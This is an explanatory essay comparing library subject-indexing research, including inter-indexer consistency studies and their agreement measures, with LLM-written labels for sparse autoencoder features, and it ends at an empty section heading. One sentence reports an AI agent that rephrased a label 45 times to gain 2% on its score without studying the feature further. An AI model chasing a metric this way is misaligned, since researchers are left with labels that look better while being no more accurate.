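# What subject indexing research teaches about naming neural network features

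## What is a feature label, and why is writing one like indexing a document?

A feature label is a short text that describes what one unit of a neural network's internal activity represents. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work on the inside, need thousands of these labels, and a language model usually writes them. In subject indexing, a much older practice, librarians and database producers describe books, articles and films in a few words so that other people can find them. Since the 1950s they have also studied how well they do this, including how often two indexers choose the same words, whether a fixed list of terms helps, and what changes when software does the indexing. Few studies have applied these results to feature labels, and whether they apply depends on how similar the two tasks are.

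### From activations to features

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has an activation, a long list of numbers that later layers use to compute the next word. Each number in the list is the value of one neuron. Neurons are hard to study individually because, on the standard view, many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation, called superposition, in which a network represents far more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap in the same space.

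A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to pull the overlapping features apart. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of strengths, f:

f = ReLU(Wx + c)

Here W and c are numbers learned in training, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a direction in the space of activations, each f is the strength of that direction on the current token, and b is a constant. A direction and its strength make one feature, and the m features make up the feature dictionary. Training reduces both the squared error of the rebuilt activation and a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty pushes nearly all strengths to zero, so the list f is also called a sparse code. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that typically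 fewer than 1% of the features are active on any one input.

This design is based on the idea that a large body of text covers many concepts while a single sentence contains only a few, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) write in *Position*. When it works, the features are easy to recognise. Kim and colleagues describe one feature that activates on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another that activates on misspellings such as "freind" and "recieve". But training doesn't name the features. It gives each one only a number and a direction, and someone has to work out what the feature represents from the texts that activate it.

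That is too much reading for people. Kim and colleagues put the typical dictionary at 16,384 to 262,144 features. At an assumed five minutes per feature, one person working forty hours a week would need about eight months for the smallest and more than ten years for the largest. A model also has many places to attach an SAE. Qwen3-1.7B is a small open model with 28 layers, and He and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in every layer. Even with the smaller of their two dictionary sizes, this makes more than 1.3 million features for one model. Studies that relied on human reading have often sampled only around a hundred features.

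### How a label gets written and scored

The solution was to have a language model do the reading. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe the now-standard procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, and public sites such as Neuronpedia display labels made this way.

They first ran a sample of 10 million tokens through the model and recorded where each feature was active. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features in a layer never activated on the sample, so there was nothing to base their labels on.

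For each remaining feature, an explainer, the language model Llama 3.1 70B, received forty snippets of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and was asked to describe concisely what the snippets had in common. One set of snippets contained "circle back", "will return to" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer labelled that feature as prepositions and verbs for movement or change, often a return or reversal. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

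The next step is to score the label. In an older method, simulation, a judge (again a language model) uses the label to predict how strongly the feature responds to each token, which is slow and expensive. Paulo and colleagues replaced it with simpler tests. In *detection*, the judge receives the label and a mix of texts and picks out those that should activate the feature. The detection score measures how often the judge is right. *Fuzzing* is similar, but some tokens in each text are marked, and the judge has to pick out the texts in which the marked tokens are the ones that activated the feature.

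A small invented example shows how the two can come apart. Suppose a feature activates on the word "bank" when it means the edge of a river. The detection test uses eight texts:

- Active: "They tied the boat to the bank." "A heron stood on the bank." "Willows grew along the bank." "The flood wore away the bank."
- Not active: "The bank raised its fees." "She works at a bank." "The river froze in January." "The train was late."

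The fuzzing example uses the same four active texts, with "bank" marked in the sentences about the boat and the willows, but "heron" and "flood" marked in the other two. A judge that applied each label literally would score as follows.

| Label | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| The word "bank" | 6 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Rivers and what is found near them | 7 of 8 | 2 of 4 |
| "Bank" in the sense of a river's edge | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |

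The label "the word 'bank'" identifies the right token but misses the context, so it scores well on fuzzing and worse on detection. The label about rivers does the reverse. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score for this reason. They also compared the scores with people's ratings of 81 labels. The rank correlation (1 means identical order) was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection, so both scores are useful but can't replace a human reader.

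A label's detection score depends heavily on which non-activating texts are used. Without the two sentences about money in the example, "the word 'bank'" would also get a perfect detection score. Random texts seldom contain such near misses, and Paulo and colleagues say the choice of non-activating texts still needs improvement. Cost also discourages testing. At the prices they list, detection with the same Llama model costs $588 per 100,000 features, roughly thirty times as much as writing the labels.

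*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats a feature description as a hypothesis about how the feature behaves. It rates the evidence for a label as weak if it consists only of chosen activating examples, and as moderate if the label correctly predicts where the feature is active and inactive in unseen texts. For stronger evidence, the label must also stay accurate on near misses and distinguish the feature from similar ones.

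### What indexers do

The international standard for indexing, ISO's *Documentation — Methods for examining documents, determining their subjects, and selecting indexing terms* (1985), sets out three stages that overlap in practice: examining the document, identifying its main concepts, and expressing them in the terms of the indexing language. The US National Library of Medicine, which indexes the biomedical literature, teaches indexing as two steps, and the encyclopedia of the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO) also divides it this way. The indexer decides what the item is about and then translates that into terms.

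Either step can go wrong independently of the other. In a class for cataloguers, the National Library of Medicine uses *Foo-foo Dust*, a film about a sex worker addicted to crack and her son. The title is a street name for the drug, but a cataloguer who relied on it might think the film was about allergens, and no list of terms could correct that mistake. ISO advises against indexing from titles alone. The other step, translation, replaces the document's wording with the library's term. In an example from *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*, a study of indexing errors in the PubMed database, an article may say "heart attacks" throughout while the library's term is "myocardial infarction". Once the article is indexed under that term, a searcher who uses it will find the article whatever wording its author used.

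"Myocardial infarction" is here an *index term*, a word or phrase assigned to a document to describe its subject. It comes from a *controlled vocabulary*, a fixed list of permitted terms with rules for their use, and usually with synonyms and scope notes to guide people to the right one. *The road from manual to automatic semantic indexing of biomedical literature* (Krithara, Mork and colleagues, 2023) reports that the library's own list, Medical Subject Headings or MeSH, grew from 4,300 terms when it came out in 1960 to more than 30,000 by 2022. Some libraries also allow terms that aren't on their list. At ZBW, a German library for economics, indexers first assign terms from a thesaurus of around 6,000, and may then add free keywords for topics it doesn't cover. *Reading the Neighborhood* (2026) describes how these keywords become candidates for a later edition of the thesaurus.

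The depth of indexing depends on *exhaustivity*, which is how many of a document's aspects its terms cover, and *specificity*, which is how narrowly each term picks out what it stands for. For an article on aspirin for preventing strokes in people with diabetes, assigning only "stroke" is less exhaustive than assigning "aspirin", "stroke" and "diabetes". Replacing "aspirin" with "drugs" still covers the treatment, but less specifically. The indexing scholar F. W. Lancaster thought indexing had only two fundamental rules, which ISKO's encyclopedia quotes: an indexer should include every topic of interest to the users that the document treats in substance, and should index each one as specifically as the vocabulary allows and the users need. The first rule concerns exhaustivity and applies when analyzing the document, while the second concerns specificity and applies when translating that analysis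 into index terms.

### The two tasks side by side

Like an indexer, a feature labeller has to decide what an item is about and then put that into words for someone else. The other people and tools involved in the two tasks also correspond.

| Subject indexing | Feature labelling |
|---|---|
| Document | Feature, known through the texts that activate it |
| Indexer | Explainer |
| Index terms | Label |
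| Controlled vocabulary | Usually none: the explainer words the label freely |
| Searcher looking for documents on a topic | Auditor looking for the features behind a model's behaviour |
| Retrieval test | Detection score |

This table is an analogy, but interpretability researchers have come close to making the same comparison. For one of their scores that takes less compute, Paulo and colleagues treat the label as a search query and the texts as documents, and check whether a search with that query ranks the texts that activate the feature above the rest. Kim and colleagues borrow from qualitative research, where several people code the same material and compare results. They treat three explainers as coders and take agreement among them as a sign of reliability.

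The row on testing is perhaps the closest match. ISO recommends checking indexing quality through recall (the share of relevant documents that a search finds) and precision (the share of found documents that are relevant). Detection measures the same two things for a label, with activating texts in place of relevant documents.

Explainers and indexers also both work from partial evidence. An explainer sees forty snippets out of perhaps thousands. Film indexers often work from a title or synopsis because watching every film to the end takes too long. ISO accepts this but recommends that the indexer be able to view the film when the written description seems inadequate. An explainer given a fixed prompt with forty snippets has no way to see more.

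Exhaustivity and specificity can also describe feature labels, if applied with a little care. Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from the snippets with the strongest activation to labels written from a sample of the whole activation range. Labels from the strongest snippets were concise and specific but failed to cover the weaker activations. Labels from the whole range covered more, but some were too broad to be informative. Indexers would recognize this problem, although the paper doesn't use their terms for it.

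### Where the likeness fails

Authors write documents to be understood, and they supply titles, abstracts, headings and conclusions, which are the parts ISO tells indexers to look at. A feature, by contrast, exists because it helped to rebuild activations efficiently, and it may have no subject at all. Kim and colleagues' categories of failure include "noisy activation", where the activating texts have no coherent pattern, and "incoherent splitting", where, for instance, two features divide the vocabulary of mathematics between them along no discernible line. An explainer asked to describe such a feature will tend to give a description anyway, and there is no author or reference label to check it against.

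This contrast is easy to overstate, because indexers disagree about whether a document's subject can be found in the document alone. *Semiotics and indexing* treats indexing as an interpretation of the document for future use, rather than a neutral record. ISKO's encyclopedia describes a long dispute between those who look for the subject in the document and those who think it depends on users' needs. If the second group is right, the same feature could have two different good labels, one for a safety auditor and one for a linguist.

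In another respect, a feature is easier to label than a document. A researcher can strengthen or weaken a feature inside the model and see how the output changes, but an indexer can't do this with an article. These interventions may reveal effects that the activating texts don't show. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a feature that activates on words about cats but, when strengthened, makes the model favour words like "cute" and "lovely". "Cats" and "cute" each describe only part of what the feature does. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that had no simple description in terms of its input, yet made the model produce words related to reputation. Among the features they tested, those with low fuzzing scores tended slightly to have effects on the output that were easier to describe.

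A successful intervention shows what a feature can do when someone edits it, but not necessarily what it does in ordinary use. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case in which an edit changed the model's answer through a route that the model did not use before the edit.

The last difference, which affects much of the comparison, is that a document gets many terms and a feature usually gets one phrase. Krithara and colleagues counted an average of 12.68 MeSH terms per article in a set of 16.2 million biomedical articles. Human indexers at the library read the full text and assigned terms for the central concepts and for every other topic discussed at any length, according to *12 years on*, a paper on the library's indexing software. ISO opposes any arbitrary limit on the number of terms. Paulo and colleagues, however, believe that shorter feature labels are generally more useful. One phrase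 may well be enough if a feature stands for a single concept, as the designers of SAEs intend. The cat feature would need two, so a labeller limited to one must either cover both sides vaguely or name one of them exactly.

When two indexers each assign twelve terms to an article, a researcher can measure their agreement by counting the terms they share. But if two explainers label the same feature "feline animals" and "mentions of cats", the labels have no words in common even though they mean nearly the same thing. Someone has to judge how close the two phrases are before a researcher can calculate agreement.

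## How often do trained indexers agree with each other?

In well-run databases, two trained indexers describing the same article agree on about half of the distinct terms they use between them. In most studies, they agree on closer to a third. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva (2011), in *Evaluation of controlled vocabularies by inter-indexer consistency*, reviewed tests since the 1960s and found results of roughly 10% to 60%. They concluded that inconsistency is inherent in indexing. The meaning of each percentage depends on the formula used to calculate it.

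### Two ways to count shared terms

Most studies use a measure that R. S. Hooper published at IBM in 1965. It divides the number of terms that two indexers share by the number of distinct terms they used between them. If one indexer assigns a terms, the other assigns b, and c terms appear on both lists, then:

Hooper = c / (a + b − c)

L. Rolling's measure, from 1981, divides twice the shared terms by the combined length of the two lists:

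Rolling = 2c / (a + b)

Suppose the lists have 10 and 8 terms and share 6. Between them the indexers used 12 distinct terms, so Hooper's measure gives 6/12, or 50%. Rolling's gives 12/18, or 67%.

Both measures give 0% when the lists share nothing and 100% when they are identical. Otherwise, Rolling's figure is higher. For a single pair of lists, R = 2H / (1 + H), where H is Hooper's value and R is Rolling's. The gap is widest, at about 17 percentage points, when Hooper's value is near 41%, well within the range most studies report. An agreement of 45% by Rolling's measure is 29% by Hooper's.

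Published averages can't be converted exactly from one measure to the other, because the relation is a curve and agreement varies from record to record. Leininger (2000), in *Interindexer consistency in PsychINFO*, calculated both measures for 60 records that the psychology database PsycINFO had processed twice by accident. The average was 49.0% by Hooper's measure and 63.3% by Rolling's. Converting the Hooper average with the formula gives 65.8%, which is 2.5 percentage points too high.

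Both measures also lower the score when one list is longer than the other, even if the indexers never contradict each other. *Johdonmukaisuuden laskeminen tiedon tallennuksen ja haun tutkimuksessa* (Iivonen, 1993), a Finnish article on calculating consistency, gives the example of a book about labour disputes at a paper mill. One indexer chose "labour disputes", "paper industry" and "company democracy". Another chose the same three and added "Finland" and "strikes". Their agreement by Hooper's measure is 3/5, or 60%. An asymmetric measure, which scores each indexer separately against the other, would show that the second list contains 100% of the first and the first contains 60% of the second.

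With more than two indexers, researchers usually average the scores of all the pairs, so one unusual indexer can have a large effect. In the same example, three indexers agree with each other at 31.1% on average. A fourth, who chose "trade union movement" and a different Finnish word for labour disputes, shares no term with the others and lowers the average to 15.6%. Agreement is lower still when only the terms that every indexer used are counted. Iivonen reports a test in which ten indexers described ten books with 167 different terms, and only three of those terms were common to all ten indexers.

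### What the main studies found

Researchers can compare two descriptions of one document by asking indexers to work through a test set, or by looking for documents indexed twice by mistake in a database. Indexers in a test may work differently because they know someone will compare their work, a problem that accidental duplicates avoid.

Researchers have done both kinds of study on MEDLINE, the National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical articles. *12 years on* compares several of them using Hooper's measure. F. W. Lancaster's 1968 test used three indexers and 16 articles, and Lawrence Leonard's 1975 test used 100 articles. Funk and Reid, in *Indexing consistency in MEDLINE* (1983), found 760 articles from 42 journal issues that the library had indexed twice.

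Other researchers compared separate organisations. In *Indexing Consistency* (1991), Reich and Biever studied 236 articles from 1986 that both the US National Agricultural Library and Britain's Commonwealth Agricultural Bureaux had indexed, using the same thesaurus of 48,000 terms. To make the comparison fair, Reich and Biever corrected spelling errors, Americanised British spellings and removed place names, which the American library recorded elsewhere. In *A Study of Indexing Consistency Between Library of Congress and British Library* (1991), Tonta compared the subject headings that cataloguers at the two libraries gave to the same 82 titles on library and information science. Both libraries took these headings from the Library of Congress's list.

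| Study | Items compared | Hooper | Rolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, MEDLINE | 16 articles | 46.1% | – |
| Leonard, MEDLINE | 100 articles | 48.2% | – |
| Funk and Reid, MEDLINE | 760 articles | 55.4% | – |
| Leininger, PsycINFO | 60 records | 49.0% | 63.3% |
| Reich and Biever, crop science | 185 articles | about 13% | 24% |
| Reich and Biever, animal nutrition | 51 articles | about 29% | 45% |
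| Tonta, two national libraries | 82 titles | 16% | – |

Reich and Biever published only the 24% and 45% figures, using a formula of Rolling's type. The Hooper values beside them follow from the average list lengths and matches that they report. On Hooper's measure, agreement for the animal nutrition articles is about 29%, compared with Lancaster's 46.1%, although the published 45% makes the two results look almost equal.

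Within MEDLINE, agreement was higher in the duplicates than in the two tests, the opposite of what we would expect if being watched made indexers more careful and more consistent with each other. But 16 articles are too few to support much, and the studies are fifteen years apart, so the difference may have nothing to do with observation.

Indexers who shared an employer agreed more often than those who shared only a vocabulary. Colleagues at MEDLINE and PsycINFO agreed on about half of their terms, while the agricultural and national libraries agreed on between 13% and 29%. These studies also differ in subject, vocabulary and number of terms, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of working in one place. Still, a common thesaurus was clearly not enough to produce close agreement between the two agricultural organisations.

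MEDLINE's results are good by the field's standards. Leonard's 1977 review, *Inter-indexer consistency studies, 1954-1975*, covered 34 studies, and a later review by Karen Markey covered 25. According to Iivonen, average agreement ranged from 12.6% to 65% in Leonard's review and from 4% to 82% in Markey's, with most averages around 30% to 40%. The studies calculated agreement in different ways, so these ranges are only a rough guide. Funk and Reid thought that MEDLINE, with its trained indexers and quality control, was probably the state of the art among manually indexed databases.

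Some of the lowest agreement figures are for pictures. Vaughan Hughes and Rafferty (2011), in *Inter‐indexer consistency in graphic materials indexing at the National Library of Wales*, had several indexers assign subject terms from a controlled vocabulary to identical images. Agreement ranged from 10.8% to 48.0% and differed little between photographs and other images. The study was small and limited to one institution, but it may be a closer parallel to feature labelling than studies of article indexing are, because neither pictures nor features come with an abstract that states their subject.

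### Short compulsory lists and large vocabularies

The overall MEDLINE figure of 55.4% combines very different kinds of term. Funk and Reid's 760 articles gave these results by Hooper's measure:

| Kind of term | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Check tags, such as "Male" | 74.7% |
| Place names, such as "Paris" | 56.6% |
| Other main headings, such as "Lung" | 48.2% |

Check tags are a small group of terms for routine facts about a study, including the species, sex and age group of its subjects. The library's indexing software treats 40 terms as check tags, and indexers must include the ones that apply to each article. For the other headings, an indexer has to think of the concept, decide whether the article discusses it enough, and find the right term in a vocabulary that had 27,455 headings in 2015. PsycINFO shows a similar gap, with 66.2% agreement on its own check tags and 49.0% overall.

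Indexers who must go through the same short list for every article are less likely to leave something out, which is a common cause of disagreement. The facts on the list are also easier to settle. For example, an indexer can usually find out from the methods section whether the rats in an experiment were male.

Some of the higher agreement on check tags may be due to chance, which neither Hooper's measure nor Rolling's corrects for. Suppose two indexers each put the tag "Humans" on 80% of articles at random. Both would use it on 64% of the articles and at least one would use it on 96%, so their agreement by Hooper's measure would be 67%. Two indexers who each drew 12 headings at random from 27,455 would have an average of about 0.005 headings in common per article. Comparing the 48% agreement on main headings with the 75% on check tags therefore understates how far agreement on main headings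 is above chance.

Indexers can also disagree completely when the vocabulary is small. Sievert and Andrews (1991), in *Indexing consistency in Information Science Abstracts*, studied duplicate entries in a database whose rules required one main heading and one or two subheadings from a very small list. The indexing matched completely almost half of the time and not at all almost half of the time. Sievert and Andrews suggest that the small vocabulary and the limit on terms may explain this pattern. With so few terms on each record, there is little room for partial agreement. The descriptors from the small list were the most consistent kind of term, and the identifiers, which indexers could take from ordinary language, were the least consistent.

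Agreement also varied with subject matter. In MEDLINE, terms for anatomy, organisms and chemicals appeared more often than expected in articles with high agreement, while terms for techniques, psychology and health care were among those that did so in articles with low agreement. A plausible reason is that organs and drugs have established names and clear limits, while health care topics can overlap. If the same holds for features, labellers should agree more easily about a feature that responds to chemical names than about one that responds to evasive answers, but this is an inference from indexing.

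### Why indexers disagree

Indexers disagree partly about exhaustivity, or how much to include. At the National Library of Wales, individual indexers' averages ranged from 2.5 to 4.7 terms per image. Even if every term on the shorter lists also appeared on the longer ones, two indexers at these extremes could agree at most about 53% by Hooper's measure (2.5 divided by 4.7). The two agricultural organisations in Reich and Biever's study had similar averages, 8.2 and 8.9 terms per article, but their numbers for individual articles were often far apart.

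Some studies found lower agreement when indexers assigned more terms, while another found higher agreement. In Sievert and Andrews's data, agreement seemed to fall as the number of terms per article rose. Reich and Biever also found a lower percentage of matching terms where lists were longer. Their crop science articles averaged 2.2 matching terms and their animal nutrition articles 2.6, but the crop science lists were much longer, so the matches made up a smaller share of them. For the Welsh pictures, by contrast, agreement tended to be higher when there were more terms. Perhaps an indexer who chooses only two or three terms for a picture leaves out obvious subjects that a colleague includes, and a fourth term would cover one of them. In an article that already has nine terms, the tenth is more likely to be a minor point that only one indexer noticed.

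Indexers also choose different concepts. In MEDLINE, they were more consistent about an article's central concepts than about its peripheral ones, and the article's length and language made no difference. In PsycINFO, Leininger found 43.2% agreement when comparing only the terms that indexers had marked as major. Agreement rose to 49.3% when major terms could match any term in the other record, which suggests that indexers sometimes agreed that a subject was present but disagreed about its importance.

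Iivonen reports, however, that indexers agree considerably more often on which concepts to index than on which terms to use for them. An earlier study, *Interindexer consistency and the indexing environment* (Iivonen, 1990), also found that consistency differed clearly depending on whether it was measured by terms, concepts or aspects, although agreement between organisations was low overall. In the two-step account of indexing, much of the disagreement therefore arises in the second step, when indexers translate concepts into terms.

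The agricultural thesaurus contained many terms with nearly the same meaning, which led indexers to choose different ones. For the same concept in the same document, one organisation wrote "planting date" and the other "sowing date", or one "crop density" and the other "plant density". Terms for cold caused more confusion. The British indexers used "winter hardiness" where the American library used "cold stress", and "cold resistance" where the American library used "winter hardiness". A searcher interested in how plants respond to cold would have to try all three terms, and would lose the precision that a detailed vocabulary is supposed to provide.

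Similar mismatches occur when two indexers understand a document the same way but choose terms of different specificity. One British record used the collective term "rumen gases" where the American record named the three gases discussed. In another case, the British record listed five species of grass and the American record gave only the botanical family. None of these choices is absurd, but both pairs count as complete failures under exact matching. Funk and Reid found that adding subheadings to MEDLINE terms also lowered agreement. A subheading narrows a term, as in "Lung/abnormalities", so indexers have to agree on both the term and the subheading.

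Local policy explains some of the remaining disagreement. The American agricultural library told its indexers to use scientific names for crops before harvest and common names afterwards, which contradicted the instructions in the thesaurus. The British indexers chose terms for the printed indexes first and could then add others for online searching. A comparison of the records would therefore show two indexers using different words for wheat, even though both had followed their instructions. Reich and Biever point out that searchers could have used such rules but usually had no access to them.

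These causes have different remedies. A rule about how many aspects to cover may reduce differences in exhaustivity, and merging near-synonyms may reduce differences in wording. Neither helps much when two people disagree about an item's subject. A single agreement percentage can't show which cause is the main one, so a study of feature labels would need to sort disagreements by type as well as count them.

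### The same indexer, months later

Two indexers might disagree because they have lasting differences in how they work, or because each would make different choices on another day. To tell these apart, a researcher has to measure how consistently each indexer makes the same choices when indexing the same document again.

Hurwitz (1969), in *A study of indexer consistency*, examined a system for indexing books chapter by chapter with a subject heading list and a controlled list of subheadings. Indexers indexed selected chapters again four to six months after first handling the whole book, because an indexer who repeats the work the next day may only be remembering the earlier answer. Colleagues with similar subject backgrounds and experience also indexed chapters that another indexer had completed. In both cases, Hurwitz compared the number of identical terms with the total number assigned.

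Studies in which one person repeats the same task are much rarer than comparisons between people. Iivonen reports that indexers agreed clearly more with themselves than with one another, on both concepts and terms. Raya Fidel found the same for people searching databases, especially when the request was difficult. Much of the disagreement between indexers therefore seems to come from stable habits, which training and shared rules might change. The disagreement that remains when one person repeats the task is a separate problem, and comparisons between people can't measure it.

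In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues reviewed annotation checks in language processing research and found that researchers there also rarely report whether annotators agree with their own earlier judgements. The equivalent check for feature labels is to run the same explainer more than once on the same snippets. If its labels vary, the difference between two explainers may be no larger than the difference between two runs of the same explainer.

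### From lists of terms to a single label

Hooper's and Rolling's measures are of little use when each list has only one item, because both can then give only 0% or 100%. Leininger's results for PsycINFO's classification codes come close to this case. The two measures gave 44.2% and 45.0%, and one would expect such similar figures if most records matched either completely or not at all. To measure agreement between two feature labels, a researcher has to decide what counts as a match.

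The simplest way to measure agreement is to count exact matches. Iivonen defends this rule for index terms, even when it counts singular and plural forms as different, because many search systems do the same. Exact matching is reasonable when indexers choose from a fixed list, but much less useful when they write their own terms. In 1981 the British information association Aslib had 16 volunteers index articles from *New Scientist*, using up to ten terms of their own per article. No term was common to all 16 volunteers, and only one was common to 15. Feature labels are usually whole phrases, so identical wording should be even rarer.

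Counting shared words in the labels doesn't solve this. "Feline animals" and "mentions of cats" score 0% by Hooper's measure. "Mentions of cats" and "mentions of dogs" share two of their four distinct words and score 50%, although they describe different features.

Another approach, used by Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva, gives full credit for very similar terms and half credit when one term is a more specific version of the other. In one of their examples, an indexer chose "librarianship", "cite frequency" and "biomedical journals", and another chose "librarianship", "medical documentation", "impact factor" and "scientific journals". The shared term counts as 1 and the pair of journal terms counts as 0.5. Hooper's measure then gives 1.5 / (3 + 4 − 1.5), or 27%, compared with 17% under exact matching.

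Such rules can greatly change the result. When Tonta accepted partial matches between the two national libraries, average agreement rose from 16% to 36% for the same headings. Medelyan and Witten (2006), in *Measuring inter-indexer consistency using a thesaurus*, proposed a more systematic method. They represent the indexers' terms as vectors, measure how closely the vectors point in the same direction, and use relations between terms in the thesaurus to give credit for related meanings. Free-text labels have no thesaurus, so a person or language model has to rate their similarity, and the measured agreement depends partly on how consistent that rater is.

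A researcher can also ignore the labels' wording and compare which texts they cover. A judge reads one label at a time and picks out the texts that fit it, as in a detection test. The researcher can then apply Hooper's measure to the texts instead of the terms. Of the eight invented sentences about banks and rivers in the detection example, "the word 'bank'", taken literally, covers six, including the two about money. "Rivers and what is found near them" covers five, including the one about the frozen river, and "'Bank' in the sense of a river's edge" covers four.

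| Labels compared | Texts both cover | Texts at least one covers | Hooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "bank"; a river's edge | 4 | 6 | 67% |
| Rivers and what is near them; a river's edge | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| The word "bank"; rivers and what is near them | 4 | 7 | 57% |

This method counts differently worded labels as similar when they cover much the same texts, so partial scores are possible again. But as with detection scores, the result depends on which near misses the test set includes.

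## Do people and language models describe the same feature in the same way?

People and language models often describe the same feature differently, although few studies have measured by how much. In the most direct comparison, human experts' labels scored well below a language model's. But the experts worked from different evidence and had a different idea of what makes a good label, and these differences seem to explain much of the disagreement.

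### Human experts, an agent and an automatic pipeline

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three sets of labels for 27 features of Google's small model Gemma-2-2B. The features came from a layer 20 SAE with about 16,000 features.

Delphi, a software library from the research group EleutherAI, produced one set of labels using much the same procedure as Paulo and colleagues. Another set came from an agent, a language model that could look at weaker activations, write test sentences, strengthen the feature to see how the output changed, score its draft label and try again. Human interpretability researchers wrote the remaining labels, using Neuronpedia to test prompts and strengthen features.

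| Score | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features won | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The summary at the top of their post mixes two measures. It gives the humans' detection score (58%) but the overall averages for the agent (82%) and Delphi (84%). The humans trailed Delphi by 27 percentage points on detection and by 16 on the overall average.

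The human labels trailed by less than two points on the embedding score, which is based on search and needs no judge, so nearly all of the gap comes from the two tests that use one. Perhaps the judge handled the human labels poorly, or perhaps the embedding score is too coarse to separate good labels from bad ones.

One example suggests that the judge can be responsible for a human label's low score. Delphi labelled a feature that activates on "so far" with just that phrase, and the label's detection score was 97.5%. The human expert wrote that the feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". That label scored 59%, even though any text that fits Delphi's label also fits the human one. A careful judge would give the human label a lower score only if the non-activating texts often contained "thus far" or "to date", which would be unusual in random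 text. Parkhamchuk and Payne think that qualifications of this kind confuse the judge. Another human label, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored below chance although manual testing had supported it.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the machine labels and judged all three sets. Descriptions in a model's own style may be easier for it to apply than a person's, which would favour Delphi and the agent. Kim and colleagues also use one model in both roles for some of their labels. They acknowledge this risk but expect it to be smaller when the judge only classifies texts. The agent also had the advantage of seeing its scores while it worked. In one run it rephrased a label 45 times in pursuit of a 2% gain, without investigating the feature further. Scoring the same labels with a judge from another company would show how much of the gap depends on the shared model.

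Parkhamchuk and Payne read their result as weak evidence that the scores have a ceiling, set by how clean the features are. Some of their other findings don't fit this reading well. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both Delphi and the agent, so neither had reached a ceiling. The humans also trailed on the simplest features. On five features where a single token accounted for at least half of the activation, they averaged 70.0%, against 91.6% for the agent and 89.5% for Delphi. Messy features can't explain that gap, but five features is a very small sample.

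### What counted as a fault

The two researchers had earlier checked Delphi's labels for the first 50 features in the same dictionary. They wanted a label to cover most of the feature's activations, stay within one or two short sentences, allow for edge cases, have clear limits and mention any clear effect on the output. They judged that 19 of the 50 labels, or 38%, failed:

| Fault | Labels |
|---|---|
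| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Describes the input when the output matters more | 7 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

One factual error was the label "short substrings" for a feature that activates on tokens ending in "u". One overlong label used 89 words to list days and times, where the human expert used 14. Most of the other faults concern scope or point of view, and someone with different criteria might have accepted some of those labels. Similarly, the American and British agricultural indexers chose different words for wheat because each followed local rules.

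### The input or the output

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, by Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), examines the choice behind seven of those faults. A labeller can describe the texts that activate a feature or the words that the feature makes more likely. For the second kind of label, the simplest method needs no texts at all:

w = U · norm(d)

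Here d is the feature's direction, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and U is the matrix that turns the model's last activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest values in w belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most directly, and an explainer writes a label from those tokens. Another method is to strengthen the feature while the model processes random texts and record the tokens whose scores rise most.

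Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each label against the feature's inputs and outputs. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first five activated it more on average. For the output test, a judge read three sets of text, each written by the model under study with a different feature strengthened, and had to pick the set that matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

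Labels based on activating texts generally did better on the input test, and labels based on promoted tokens did better on the output test. For one group of Gemma-2 features, labels based on activating texts scored 49.2% on the output test, and labels based on promoted tokens scored 56.5%. Explainers that received both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features, using labels that had passed both tests:

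| Relation between the two labels | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
| Output label is a more general version of the input label | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

Two labels can combine to describe a feature. For example, a feature activates on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, the two labels suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

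*From Input to Output* reports a similar pattern for 215 features with well-supported descriptions of both what activates them and what they promote. The two descriptions had the same core meaning for 29.3% of the features. For 63.7%, they differed but had an understandable link. For example, one feature activates on tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. The remaining 7.0% had no established link, such as a feature that activates on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". The categories differ from those of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But in both studies, two descriptions that each passed their own test had the same meaning in only a minority of cases.

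Whether a feature's input or output is easier to describe may depend on the layer. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared features with the model's vocabulary, without using any texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, many features in the early layers matched a coherent group of input tokens, but this became rare after the first third of the model. Features that promoted a coherent group of output tokens were almost absent at the start and made up more than half of the features in the last layer. In Gemma-2, however, such features were common in both early and late layers. A rule to describe only the input would therefore suit some layers much better than others.

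### The strongest activations or the whole range

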